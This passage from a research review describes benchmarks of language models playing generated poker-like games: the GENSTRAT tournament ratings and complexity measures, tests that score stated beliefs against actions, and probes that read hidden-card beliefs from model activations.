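2. Some hands earn a secret look at a random card in the opponent's hand. Alice gets one if her cards are all of the same suit. Bob gets at least one if his cards are all of the same suit or include two clubs.
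3. The players bet any amount up to all their chips.
4. If nobody has folded and both have more than 3 chips left, a second round begins. Each player may peek at one of the opponent's cards, with a 50% chance of paying a chip for it. Both then draw a card, the player with more chips gets a free peek, and they bet again, 1 chip at a time.
5. Certain hands trigger further steps. In one, each player secretly chooses "Press", "Hold" or "Bluff", and the combination decides who pays whom. In another, players may swap random cards.
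6. The higher total wins the pot. Cards count at their rank (a jack is 11, a queen 12 and a king 13), but each king loses 3 points and a pair of jacks gains 3.

A king is worth only 10, the same as a ten, and the best three-card hand is two jacks and a queen, which scores 37. A player who relied on ordinary poker knowledge would overvalue kings.

The seats are also unequal. At the start, Alice earns a look in one deal out of seven and Bob in four out of seven, so Bob's early bets are more likely than Alice's to reflect knowledge of the opponent's cards.

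The paid peek in step 4 can cost a player a chip but cannot help. Both players draw right after it, which leaves each with four cards and the deck empty, so each knows that the opponent holds the four cards they do not have themselves. Neither player makes a useful decision between the peek and the draw. A model has to connect several separate rules to notice that the peek is useless.

### Five measures of complexity

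The researchers measured each game by simulation, without using any language model's results.

| Measure | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| State space | How many different situations players reach in 3,000 random deals |
| Temporal contingency | How far the ranking of actions depends on how the deal unfolds |
| Opponent dependence | How far the comparison between actions depends on the opponent's strategy |
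| Precision | How much a player loses by choosing a neighbouring action instead of the best one |
| Information | How much a player loses by ignoring their own cards |

GENSTRAT calculates temporal contingency by trying each action in many possible continuations of the same deal. Suppose there are only two continuations, and betting is worth 3 chips in the first and −1 in the second, while checking is worth 1 and −3. Betting is better by 2 chips in both, so the player doesn't need to think about what will happen, and the score is 0.

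Now suppose betting is worth 2 chips in one continuation and −2 in the other, while checking is always worth 0. The four values have a variance of 2. Half of that variance comes from one continuation being better overall. The other half comes from the advantage switching between betting and checking, and the score is this second share, 0.5.

The continuations differ in both the players' later moves and the hidden cards. A game in which a player guessed the result of a hidden coin toss would get the maximum score of 1, although it involves no planning. A high score therefore means the right action depends on things the player doesn't yet know, which may or may not include later play.

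### The tournament

Twelve models played 40,412 matches on the 50 games. Each match was a single deal, and the models played every deal twice, swapping seats the second time. The prompt told them to maximise their expected chips.

The difference between two models' ratings is their expected margin in chips per game. For example, GPT-6 Astra's rating is 3.28 above Llama 3.3 70B's, and it won by 3.20 chips per game when they played each other. The table also gives ratings with Llama left out, with their 95% intervals, and ratings on the eight games that score highest on a combined measure of complexity.

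| Model | All games | Without Llama | 95% interval | Eight hardest games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +0.72 | +0.50 | 0.30 to 0.70 | +1.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.64 | +0.41 | 0.32 to 0.50 | +1.22 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.63 | +0.40 | 0.20 to 0.61 | +0.74 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.63 | +0.35 | 0.28 to 0.43 | +1.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.45 | +0.18 | 0.07 to 0.29 | +0.72 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | +0.45 | +0.20 | 0.00 to 0.39 | +1.10 |
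| Gemini 2.5 Pro | about +0.15 | −0.06 | −0.14 to 0.01 | +0.11 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.05 | −0.17 | −0.25 to −0.09 | −0.26 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −0.14 | −0.35 | −0.44 to −0.27 | −0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | −0.47 | −0.66 | −0.74 to −0.58 | −1.07 |
| Qwen 3.5 | −0.55 | −0.79 | −0.88 to −0.70 | −1.22 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.56 | | | −4.05 |

Removing Llama lowers all the other ratings by about 0.23, because the ratings always average zero, but it barely changes their order. In Game Arena's poker, by contrast, a single weak model could account for much of another model's score.

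The order of the first four is uncertain. GPT-6 Astra played only four of the other models, and Gemini 3.8 Flash played only three. GPT-6 Astra nearly tied with GPT-5.4 (+0.02) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (−0.05), and its lead over them comes mainly from beating Claude Fable 5.1 by 0.84. The order of the two Claude models is also unclear, but Llama is clearly last.

Ranking the models by wins instead of chips favours those that win often by small amounts, so the order is noticeably different (rank correlation 0.77).

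### Where the models differ most

The models differ most in games with high temporal contingency. The gap between the best and worst models is 1.83 chips in the third of games with the least temporal contingency, 3.00 in the middle third and 4.96 in the highest third. The gap also widens in games with more possible situations, but narrows where more depends on the opponent's strategy.

The range from the first-placed model to the last is 1.69 times as wide on the eight hardest games as on all 50, partly because the stakes are larger. After adjusting for the size of typical wins and losses, it is 1.35 times as wide. The researchers also chose the weights in the combined complexity measure to bring out differences between models. When they chose the weights using half of the games and tested them on the other half, the range was still 5.2 chips, compared with 5.6 originally and 3.3 on all games.

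Harder games also have longer rulebooks, which run from about 8,600 to 39,000 characters. Controlling for rulebook length removes more than half of Llama's extra losses in games with many situations, so Llama may do worse in these games partly because it has trouble following long instructions.

The weaker models also make simple errors. Deals in which the three weakest models held weak hands account for 56% of their deficit against the top six, and the mistake that lost them the most was calling a bet with such a hand.

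### Play against an exact equilibrium

The researchers solved 27 of the games, and ten models played 1,080 matches against the equilibrium strategies. Five frontier models broke even, averaging −0.004 chips per deal (95% interval −0.24 to +0.28), while the three weakest models lost 0.88 chips per deal. These games are far smaller than full hold'em, in which even the leading models lost to GTO Wizard AI.

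The interval does not rule out small losses, so the researchers also examined 66,306 tournament decisions in 24 of the solved games. They counted how often a model chose an action that loses nothing if both players follow the equilibrium for the rest of the deal. GPT-6 Astra did so 99.1% of the time. The rate for the frontier models as a group fell from 98% in the easiest third of games to 93% in the hardest third, and the rate for the weakest models fell from 89% to 69%.

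The figures for the hardest third of the games come from only two games, because most of the others are too large to solve on one computer. The evidence for near-perfect play is therefore weakest in the games where the models' results differ most.

### Breaking even while predictable

Counting the decisions that lose no expected value (EV) detects EV mistakes but not frequency mistakes. For example, the game from seed 4968 has three cards, a jack, a queen and a king, and its rules reveal who holds the queen. A player who bets against the player with the queen must therefore have the king or the jack.

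In equilibrium, that player bets every king and bluffs with the jack 9 times in 13. So 9 of every 22 bets are bluffs, which makes calling and folding with the queen worth the same. GPT-5.4 folded the queen, while Llama and DeepSeek V3.1 always called with it. None of the three would lose anything by this against an equilibrium opponent. But an opponent who knew their habits could exploit them by bluffing GPT-5.4 with every jack and never bluffing the other two.

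In the tournament, a bet almost always meant that the player had the king, so folding to a bet was right. GPT-6 Astra worked out the equilibrium and bluffed accordingly against Llama, but Llama never folded, so each bluff lost six chips. GPT-6 Astra's rating in this game was −0.95, although it came first overall.

To test whether models randomise, the researchers gave them the same prompt ten times in situations where the equilibrium mixes actions. GPT-6 Astra changed its answer in only 9% of these situations. GPT-5.4 came closest to the equilibrium proportions, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. Some of the Google models' results are uninformative because a fixed random seed made their answers repeat.

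The researchers then calculated how much an opponent could gain from each model's habits in these situations, assuming the model played the equilibrium everywhere else. The gain was about 0.02 chips per deal against GPT-6 Astra, 0.06 on average against the top models and 0.13 against the weakest. By comparison, a player who never calls with the queen in Kuhn poker can lose up to 1/6 of a chip, or about 0.17.

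Models therefore lose little by being predictable in these small games. The figures don't include what an opponent could gain from a model's other errors, and they don't measure how much a model would lose by being predictable in a larger game, where a habit can affect many more decisions.

### Opponents with a written strategy

A further test measured exploitation. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 4 wrote programs that encoded complete strategies for 20 of the games. Other models then played against these programs. Their prompts included either the opposing program and a plain-language description of it, or no information about it. No model's score included games against its own programs.

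In five games, the researchers could calculate the best and worst possible responses to each program. They scored models on a scale from 0 for the worst response to 1 for the best. For example, if the worst response loses 4 chips and the best wins 2, a model that breaks even scores 4/6, or 0.67.

| Player | Told the strategy | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
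| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.98 | Not tested |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.97 | Not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

(Scores can exceed 1 because of luck in the sampled deals.)

The stronger models came close to the best response when they knew the opponent's strategy. In CodeClash, by contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not win more often when it could read its opponents' programs. GENSTRAT's games are simpler, and its prompt explained the strategy in words. Llama's score did not improve, so it apparently could not turn the description into a plan.

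Across all 20 games, knowing the strategy gained the models an average of 0.72 chips per game (95% interval 0.19 to 1.30). Of the three models, only GPT-5.4 had a gain clearly above zero.

A single deal gave the models almost no evidence of how their opponents played, so the scores of 0.71 and 0.81 do not show that the models had worked this out.

### Other new games

The ranking also held in games outside the original 50. The researchers predicted the models' ratings in ten further betting games from the same generator before any model played them. The rank correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.96. In ten card games without betting, the correlation with the original ranking was 0.83.

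They then built six more varied games on the same software: three card games, a board game with hidden pieces, a market in which two companies compete repeatedly, and a contract negotiation. The correlation was between 0.66 and 0.88 for each game and 0.95 for all six combined. In the negotiation, the stronger models generally claimed more of the value. With one exception, only the five weaker models accepted deals worth less to them than walking away.

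General ability explains only part of this agreement. Scores on LMArena, a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots by users' votes, had a correlation of 0.72 with the combined results. With these scores held constant, the correlation between the betting games and the six new games was still 0.90, although with only ten models the 95% interval is wide, from 0.34 to 1.00.

Familiarity with poker does not seem to explain the ranking either. The top models' lead was larger in games less like Kuhn and Leduc poker, the opposite of what memorised poker knowledge would produce.

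These correlations are much higher than those in Game Arena, where the chess and poker rankings were almost unrelated. One likely reason is the wider range of models. In the board game and the market, all five frontier models finished above average and the other five finished below, which produces a high correlation even if the order within each group changes. Claude Fable 5.1 came first in the board game but between sixth and eighth in the three card games. The new games also share GENSTRAT's software and long written rulebooks, so a model that reads rules carefully has an advantage in all of them.

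### One deal, two players, no memory

New seeds protect against memorised games, but a developer could still train a model on thousands of other GENSTRAT games. TCG-Bench's fine-tuning result suggests that this would raise the model's score. The score would then be a poorer guide to how the model handles unfamiliar games in general.

The tests also have only two players, so they cannot show how models deal with alliances.

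GENSTRAT's main limit as a test of reading opponents is that each match is a single deal, with no memory of earlier ones. The researchers had other language models grade 9,778 samples of the players' reasoning. In games with high temporal contingency, deeper planning was associated with better results. In games that depend heavily on the opponent, more reasoning about the opponent was not. Without any history, a model can only guess at an opponent's habits.

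The written strategies would suit a longer test. A model could play many deals against the same program without seeing its description, while testers tracked its score. GPT-5.4 would start near 0.81, and a rise towards 1 would show that it was learning to exploit that opponent.

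## Scoring beliefs and actions at every decision

Counting the actions that lose value, as Shadarevian and colleagues did, shows how often a model goes wrong but not why. A model may make a bad call because it misjudged the opponent's hand, or because it chose badly despite judging the hand correctly. Kingston and colleagues tried to separate these faults in a November 2026 workshop paper. At every decision, they asked small language models what they believed about the hidden cards, then compared both the belief and the action with a solver's calculations.

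Winning a hand is even weaker evidence. Suppose player one checks in Kuhn poker and player two holds the queen. Betting gains nothing, because only the king will call. If the king and the jack are equally likely, betting loses half a chip on average and checking breaks even. A player who bets still wins half of these hands, and wins the same amount each time as they would have by checking.

### Models, games and opponents

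The three models are open and have 12 to 14 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-14B, OLMo-2-13B and Mistral-Nemo. They played five games: Kuhn poker, Leduc hold'em, liar's dice with one die each, a four-card version of Goofspiel (players bid cards at the same time to win prizes), and Dark Hex on a 2 × 2 board (players try to connect opposite sides without seeing each other's pieces). Each model faced four opponents:

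- a rule that always bets;
- a program that had learned by playing against itself;
- a near-equilibrium player, which follows a strategy computed with CFR+;
- a program that assumes the model plays the equilibrium strategy, infers its hidden cards by Bayes' rule and plays the best response.

That makes 60 settings, each with one model, one game and one opponent. The main runs had 10,000 hands per setting and almost 1.2 million model decisions in total. Kingston and colleagues scored eight properties.

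| Property | What the score measures |
|---|---|
| Invariance | Whether play stays the same when the actions get new names |
| Adaptivity | Whether results improve over many hands against the same opponent |
| Randomisation | How much value the chosen actions lose, compared with random play |
| Payoff sensitivity | Whether play stays the same when all payoffs are rescaled |
| Calibration | Whether stated probabilities match how often things turn out to be true |
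| Sequential rationality | How close play is to the solver's in positions that equilibrium play almost never reaches |
| Belief | How far the stated belief is from the correct one, and whether the action fits the stated belief |
| Value of information | Whether the model makes moves that reveal something useful (Dark Hex only) |

The randomisation score is misnamed, because it measures lost value and doesn't check whether the model mixes its actions in the right proportions. The models couldn't mix at all in the main runs, because the researchers set the temperature to zero, which makes a model give the same answer whenever it sees the same prompt. Across the main runs and two further sets of runs with memory, the models clearly did better than random play on this score in 100 of 180 cases and clearly worse in 39.

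### One decision in Kuhn poker

The belief scores rely on the equilibrium posterior, which is the belief Bayes' rule gives a player whose opponent follows the equilibrium strategy. Suppose player one holds the queen and checks, and player two bets. The stated belief in this example is invented, but the researchers used this method.

1. **Correct belief.** In equilibrium, player two bets every king and a third of their jacks. The two cards were equally likely before the bet, so Bayes' rule now gives 75% for the king and 25% for the jack.
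2. **Stated belief.** Asked what player two holds, the model answers 50% king and 50% jack, as if the bet had told it nothing.
3. **Distance.** Add up the differences between the two beliefs and halve the total: (0.25 + 0.25)/2 = 0.25. The scale runs from 0 for identical beliefs to 1 for beliefs with nothing in common.
4. **Best response to the stated belief.** If the king and the jack were equally likely, calling would win 2 chips half the time and lose 2 the other half, for an average of zero. Folding loses 1 chip. The model should therefore call, and if it folds, its action doesn't fit its stated belief.

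This mismatch would not reduce expected winnings against an equilibrium opponent, because calling and folding with the queen then have the same expected value. A low consistency score therefore does not measure chips lost. By the solver's values, the models chose actions worth within 0.01 of the best available at 80% of decisions in Kuhn poker and 87% in Leduc hold'em.

The method needs no judge, whereas *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* used a language model to grade whether written reasoning matched the action.

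### How accurate and how consistent

The table gives the averages for the main runs. Chance is the share of legal actions that are best responses to the stated belief, which is how often a player acting at random would choose a best response.

| Model | Distance from the correct belief | Actions that fit the stated belief | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.250 | 52.8% | 37.6% |
| OLMo | 0.283 | 39.0% | 36.1% |
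| Mistral | 0.288 | 43.1% | 37.5% |

A belief that gives every possibility the same probability would be 0.34 to 0.35 from the correct one, so the models did somewhat better than that. This is an easy standard to beat. In Kuhn poker, it apparently gives a third of the probability to the card the player is holding. (Its average distance at some Kuhn decisions is 0.67, and an even split between two cards could never be more than 0.5 from the truth.)

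A harder standard is to take the correct belief at a player's first decision in each hand and keep it unchanged for the rest of the hand. This averages 0.17 to 0.18, better than all three models. Player two first decides after player one has acted, so player two's fixed belief already includes what that action revealed. The result therefore does not fully support Kingston and colleagues' conclusion that an agent could beat the models by stating the odds from the deal and ignoring everything afterwards.

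The comparison is fairer at later decisions in a hand, where the models' beliefs were 0.42 to 0.43 from the correct ones and the unchanging belief was 0.42 to 0.49 away. The models' beliefs were about as inaccurate as if they had learned nothing from the opponent's latest moves. In Kuhn poker, Qwen's average distance at these decisions was 0.50, which is the distance between an even split and certainty. For example, if player one checks with the jack and an equilibrium player two bets, player one can be certain that player two has the king, because an equilibrium player two never bets the queen after a check.

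Qwen's actions fitted its beliefs more often than chance in every game except Dark Hex. The clearest case was liar's dice, where 44% of its actions fitted, against 14% by chance. OLMo's overall figure averages over larger differences between games. Its actions fitted more often than chance in Leduc hold'em (58% against 46%), but none of its actions fitted in the one Goofspiel setting that counted, where chance was 36%.

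Near-ties between actions don't explain the low scores. In the worked example, a model that gave a 74% probability of a king and then folded would count as inconsistent, even though calling would be better by only 0.04 chips. When the researchers accepted any action within 0.01 of the best, the models' leads over chance changed by only about three percentage points.

The models may also have acted on more accurate beliefs that they did not state. If so, their actions should fit the correct beliefs better than the stated ones. Qwen's actions fit its stated beliefs 18 percentage points more often than chance and the correct beliefs 19 points more often, and the gap was similarly small for the other two models.

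### Actions that ignore the cards

An action can fit a belief by accident if the model always does the same thing. The researchers therefore grouped decisions by seat and legal actions, and checked whether the model's choice within each group changed with the rest of the situation. In 14 of the 60 settings, the model never faced two different situations from the same seat, so they could not check this. In another eight, the solver's most likely action never changed.

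In ten of the remaining 38 settings, the model's action never responded to the situation. In Leduc hold'em, for example, Mistral always took the same action when it had the same legal options, whatever card it held. It did so even when the researchers reversed the order of the options in the prompt, so it wasn't simply picking the first one listed. In eight other settings the model's action responded to the situation in every group, and in the last 20 it responded in only some groups.

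In settings where the action responded at most decisions, Qwen's actions fitted its stated beliefs 19 percentage points more often than chance, and Mistral's 17 points more often. OLMo's fitted 4 points less often than chance. The figures for Mistral and OLMo come from only four settings each.

### Temperature, wording and memory

Whether a model always chose the same action in a setting depended heavily on how the researchers ran it. At a temperature of 0.2, which allows some randomness, the number of settings with a constant action fell from 16 of the 46 that could be checked to 5 of 50. OLMo's play in Kuhn poker went from never varying with the situation to always varying. The belief results barely changed, with average distances of 0.252 to 0.298.

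Some of the change may come from random sampling rather than greater attention to the cards. A model that slightly favours betting with every card will always bet at temperature zero but will sometimes check at 0.2.

The wording of the prompt also affected the models' actions. With an earlier version, OLMo's actions in Kuhn poker mostly varied with the situation and Mistral's never did. With the final version, it was the other way round.

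Kingston and colleagues also gave the models memory, either a one-line running summary or that summary plus a record of recent hands. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and game, the share of constant actions was high enough at the start to fall, and it fell in nine of those. With the record of recent hands, OLMo's share fell from 100% to 29% in Kuhn poker, and Mistral's fell from 100% to 17% in Leduc hold'em. At a temperature of 0.2, the share fell in only four combinations, probably in part because fewer began with constant actions.

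The models may not have used what they remembered. A longer prompt of any kind might push a model out of a fixed response. The researchers did not test this by adding irrelevant text of the same length. Memory also made the stated beliefs less accurate. With the fullest memory, the average distance rose from 0.25 to 0.30 for Qwen, from 0.28 to 0.34 for OLMo and from 0.29 to 0.36 for Mistral.

### Adapting to a player who always bets

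The always-bet opponent is easy to exploit. In Kuhn poker, equilibrium play wins 1/9 of a chip per hand against it, while the best response wins 1/3. The best response is to fold the jack, call with the queen and never bluff, since this opponent never folds.

The adaptivity score compares a player's average winnings in the first and second thousand hands. None of the 30 combinations of model, game and memory level gave a clear result. To see what a good score would be, the researchers ran a conventional program that counts its opponent's actions and recalculates its best response every 50 hands. Against the always-bet rule in Kuhn poker, it won 0.14 chips per hand over the first 100 hands and 0.34 after that, so it had found the best response.

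Yet the program's average improved by only 0.04 chips per hand from the first thousand hands to the second, because it finished learning early. The score can't detect fast learning, so the models' unclear results don't show that they failed to adapt. Qwen improved by more, gaining 0.06 chips per hand with the fullest memory. But it also gained 0.04 against the near-equilibrium player, so better cards or generally sounder play could explain most of the improvement.

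The program's adaptation sometimes made its results worse. In Leduc hold'em against the near-equilibrium player, its losses grew from 0.09 to 0.26 chips per hand. It did not account for how the actions of that opponent depended on the card it held, so the program played a best response to the wrong strategy.

Belief scores can also penalise a model for correctly inferring how its opponent plays, because the reference belief assumes an equilibrium opponent. If player two always bets, the bet in the worked example gives no information about their card, and the correct belief is an even split between king and jack. A model that worked this out would still be marked 0.25 away from the reference belief.

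### When the researchers withhold a score

Some settings contain much less information than their 10,000 hands suggest. Goofspiel and Dark Hex involve no dealing or dice, so a model at temperature zero plays the same game repeatedly against an opponent with a fixed strategy. The average then describes only a few distinct decisions, even though it may look precise.

Kingston and colleagues therefore withhold a setting's belief scores in any of these cases:

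- The software cannot calculate the score, for example because there are fewer than 30 usable decisions.
- The model never saw two different situations that could be compared.
- The correct belief changed between situations, but the model kept stating the same belief and taking the same action.

Under this rule, the researchers kept every belief score for Kuhn poker, Leduc hold'em and liar's dice, but withheld the scores for 19 of the 24 settings in Goofspiel and Dark Hex. Twelve of the 19 had too little variety because of the game and the opponent, and two had too few distinct games. In the other five, the models failed to change their beliefs and actions when the situation changed. The researchers publish the reason for withholding each score because a failure to respond, unlike a lack of variety, is a finding about the model.

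### Two prompts and no inner belief

The model first chooses an action. A separate prompt then describes the same situation, without mentioning the action, and asks for the model's belief. A mismatch between the two therefore cannot establish that the model acted against a belief it held when it chose.

The two prompts also describe the opponent differently. The belief prompt tells the model to assume an opponent who cannot be exploited, and explains in three steps how to update the probabilities. The action prompt does not specify the opponent's strategy. A model holding the queen might call a bet because it expects many players to bluff too much. It might then give an 80% chance of a king when told to assume an unexploitable opponent. Each answer is reasonable under its own assumptions, but the pair counts as inconsistent because folding is best when the chance of a king is above 75%.

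The researchers therefore describe their result as an inconsistency in behaviour. They plan next to use the same description of the opponent in both prompts, which would remove one explanation for it. Even then, a stated belief would only be another output, and the model might have based its action on something else.

### Reading beliefs from activations

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) studied the models' activations, the lists of numbers a language model computes layer by layer before producing a word. They recorded the activations just before the model chose an action. They then fitted a linear probe, a simple formula that takes a weighted sum of the activations, to predict facts the model could not see, such as an opponent's card.

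The researchers tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B on three kinds of game: repeated games with two actions per player, a larger version of Kuhn poker with three players and 20 cards, and The Chameleon, in which one player must hide that they don't know a secret word. For four of the five hidden facts, the probes were more accurate than the models' own answers. The exception was the secret word, for which they had to use a cruder method of reading the activations.

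A probe might do the inference itself, using details of the game stored in the activations. To test this, Sobotka and colleagues fitted the same kind of formula used for the probes to the information in the prompt. It predicted the opponent's habits almost as well as the probes did, as expected, since those habits are close to a simple count of past actions. But it did no better than chance at finding the equilibrium or identifying which of two types of opponent the model faced. The probes did better on both, so the models had apparently computed part of the answer.

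The models made poor use of this information. In the two-action games, the best response to the probe's estimate earned more than the model's own play about 95% of the time. This includes very small gains, but the gains were often substantial. Llama's play covered only 34% of the distance between random choice and the best possible result, and acting on the probe's estimate would have closed 96% of the remaining gap.

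Not all of this is a failure to act on beliefs. The payoffs were random, so in about half of such games one action is better whatever the opponent does. In the paper's example, action B earns 9.6 or 7.9 points and action A earns 4.2 or 4.4. A model that chooses A has misjudged the payoffs, regardless of what it believes about the opponent. Llama also favoured the letter A. It often gave the best action a probability above 90% when that action was called A, but much less when it was called B.

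The researchers then tested whether altering the activations would change the models' actions. They pushed the activations in the direction that the probe associated with a different opponent, and compared the model's choices with those it made when it actually faced that opponent. In the two-action games, the choices shifted toward those in about 70% of trials, where 50% would be chance. For gpt-oss in Kuhn poker, the result was close to chance. Writing the probe's estimate into the prompt changed the models' actions much more, but did not reliably improve their results.

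Sobotka and colleagues call the probe's estimates "internal beliefs", meaning the most accurate estimates that a linear formula can extract from the activations, whether or not the model uses them. The weak effect of altering the activations could mean that the model had the right belief but converted it badly into an action. It could also mean that the action depended on a wider pattern of activations than the probe captured.

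### Why the results may not hold for frontier models

Kingston and colleagues limit their conclusions to models of the size they tested. None of the three is a reasoning model, and if a slightly different prompt can reverse the results for OLMo and Mistral, the scores are weak evidence of how a much larger model trained to reason before answering would perform. In GENSTRAT's solved games, Shadarevian and colleagues found that frontier models broke even against equilibrium play while weaker models lost.

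More direct evidence comes from Sobotka and colleagues, who repeated some of their tests with GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Outsiders cannot access these models' activations, so the tests covered only stated beliefs and actions. GPT-5 and Claude, which reasoned before answering, stated more accurate beliefs in almost every test and mostly lost the preference for a particular letter. They also did better when identifying the opponent took two steps of inference instead of one, whereas the open models and GPT-5.4 mini, which answered without reasoning, did worse.

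Larger games may still expose the same weakness. GPT-5.4 mini would have gained by acting on its own stated belief in only 8.5% of trials in games with two actions, but in 28.1% of trials in games with three.
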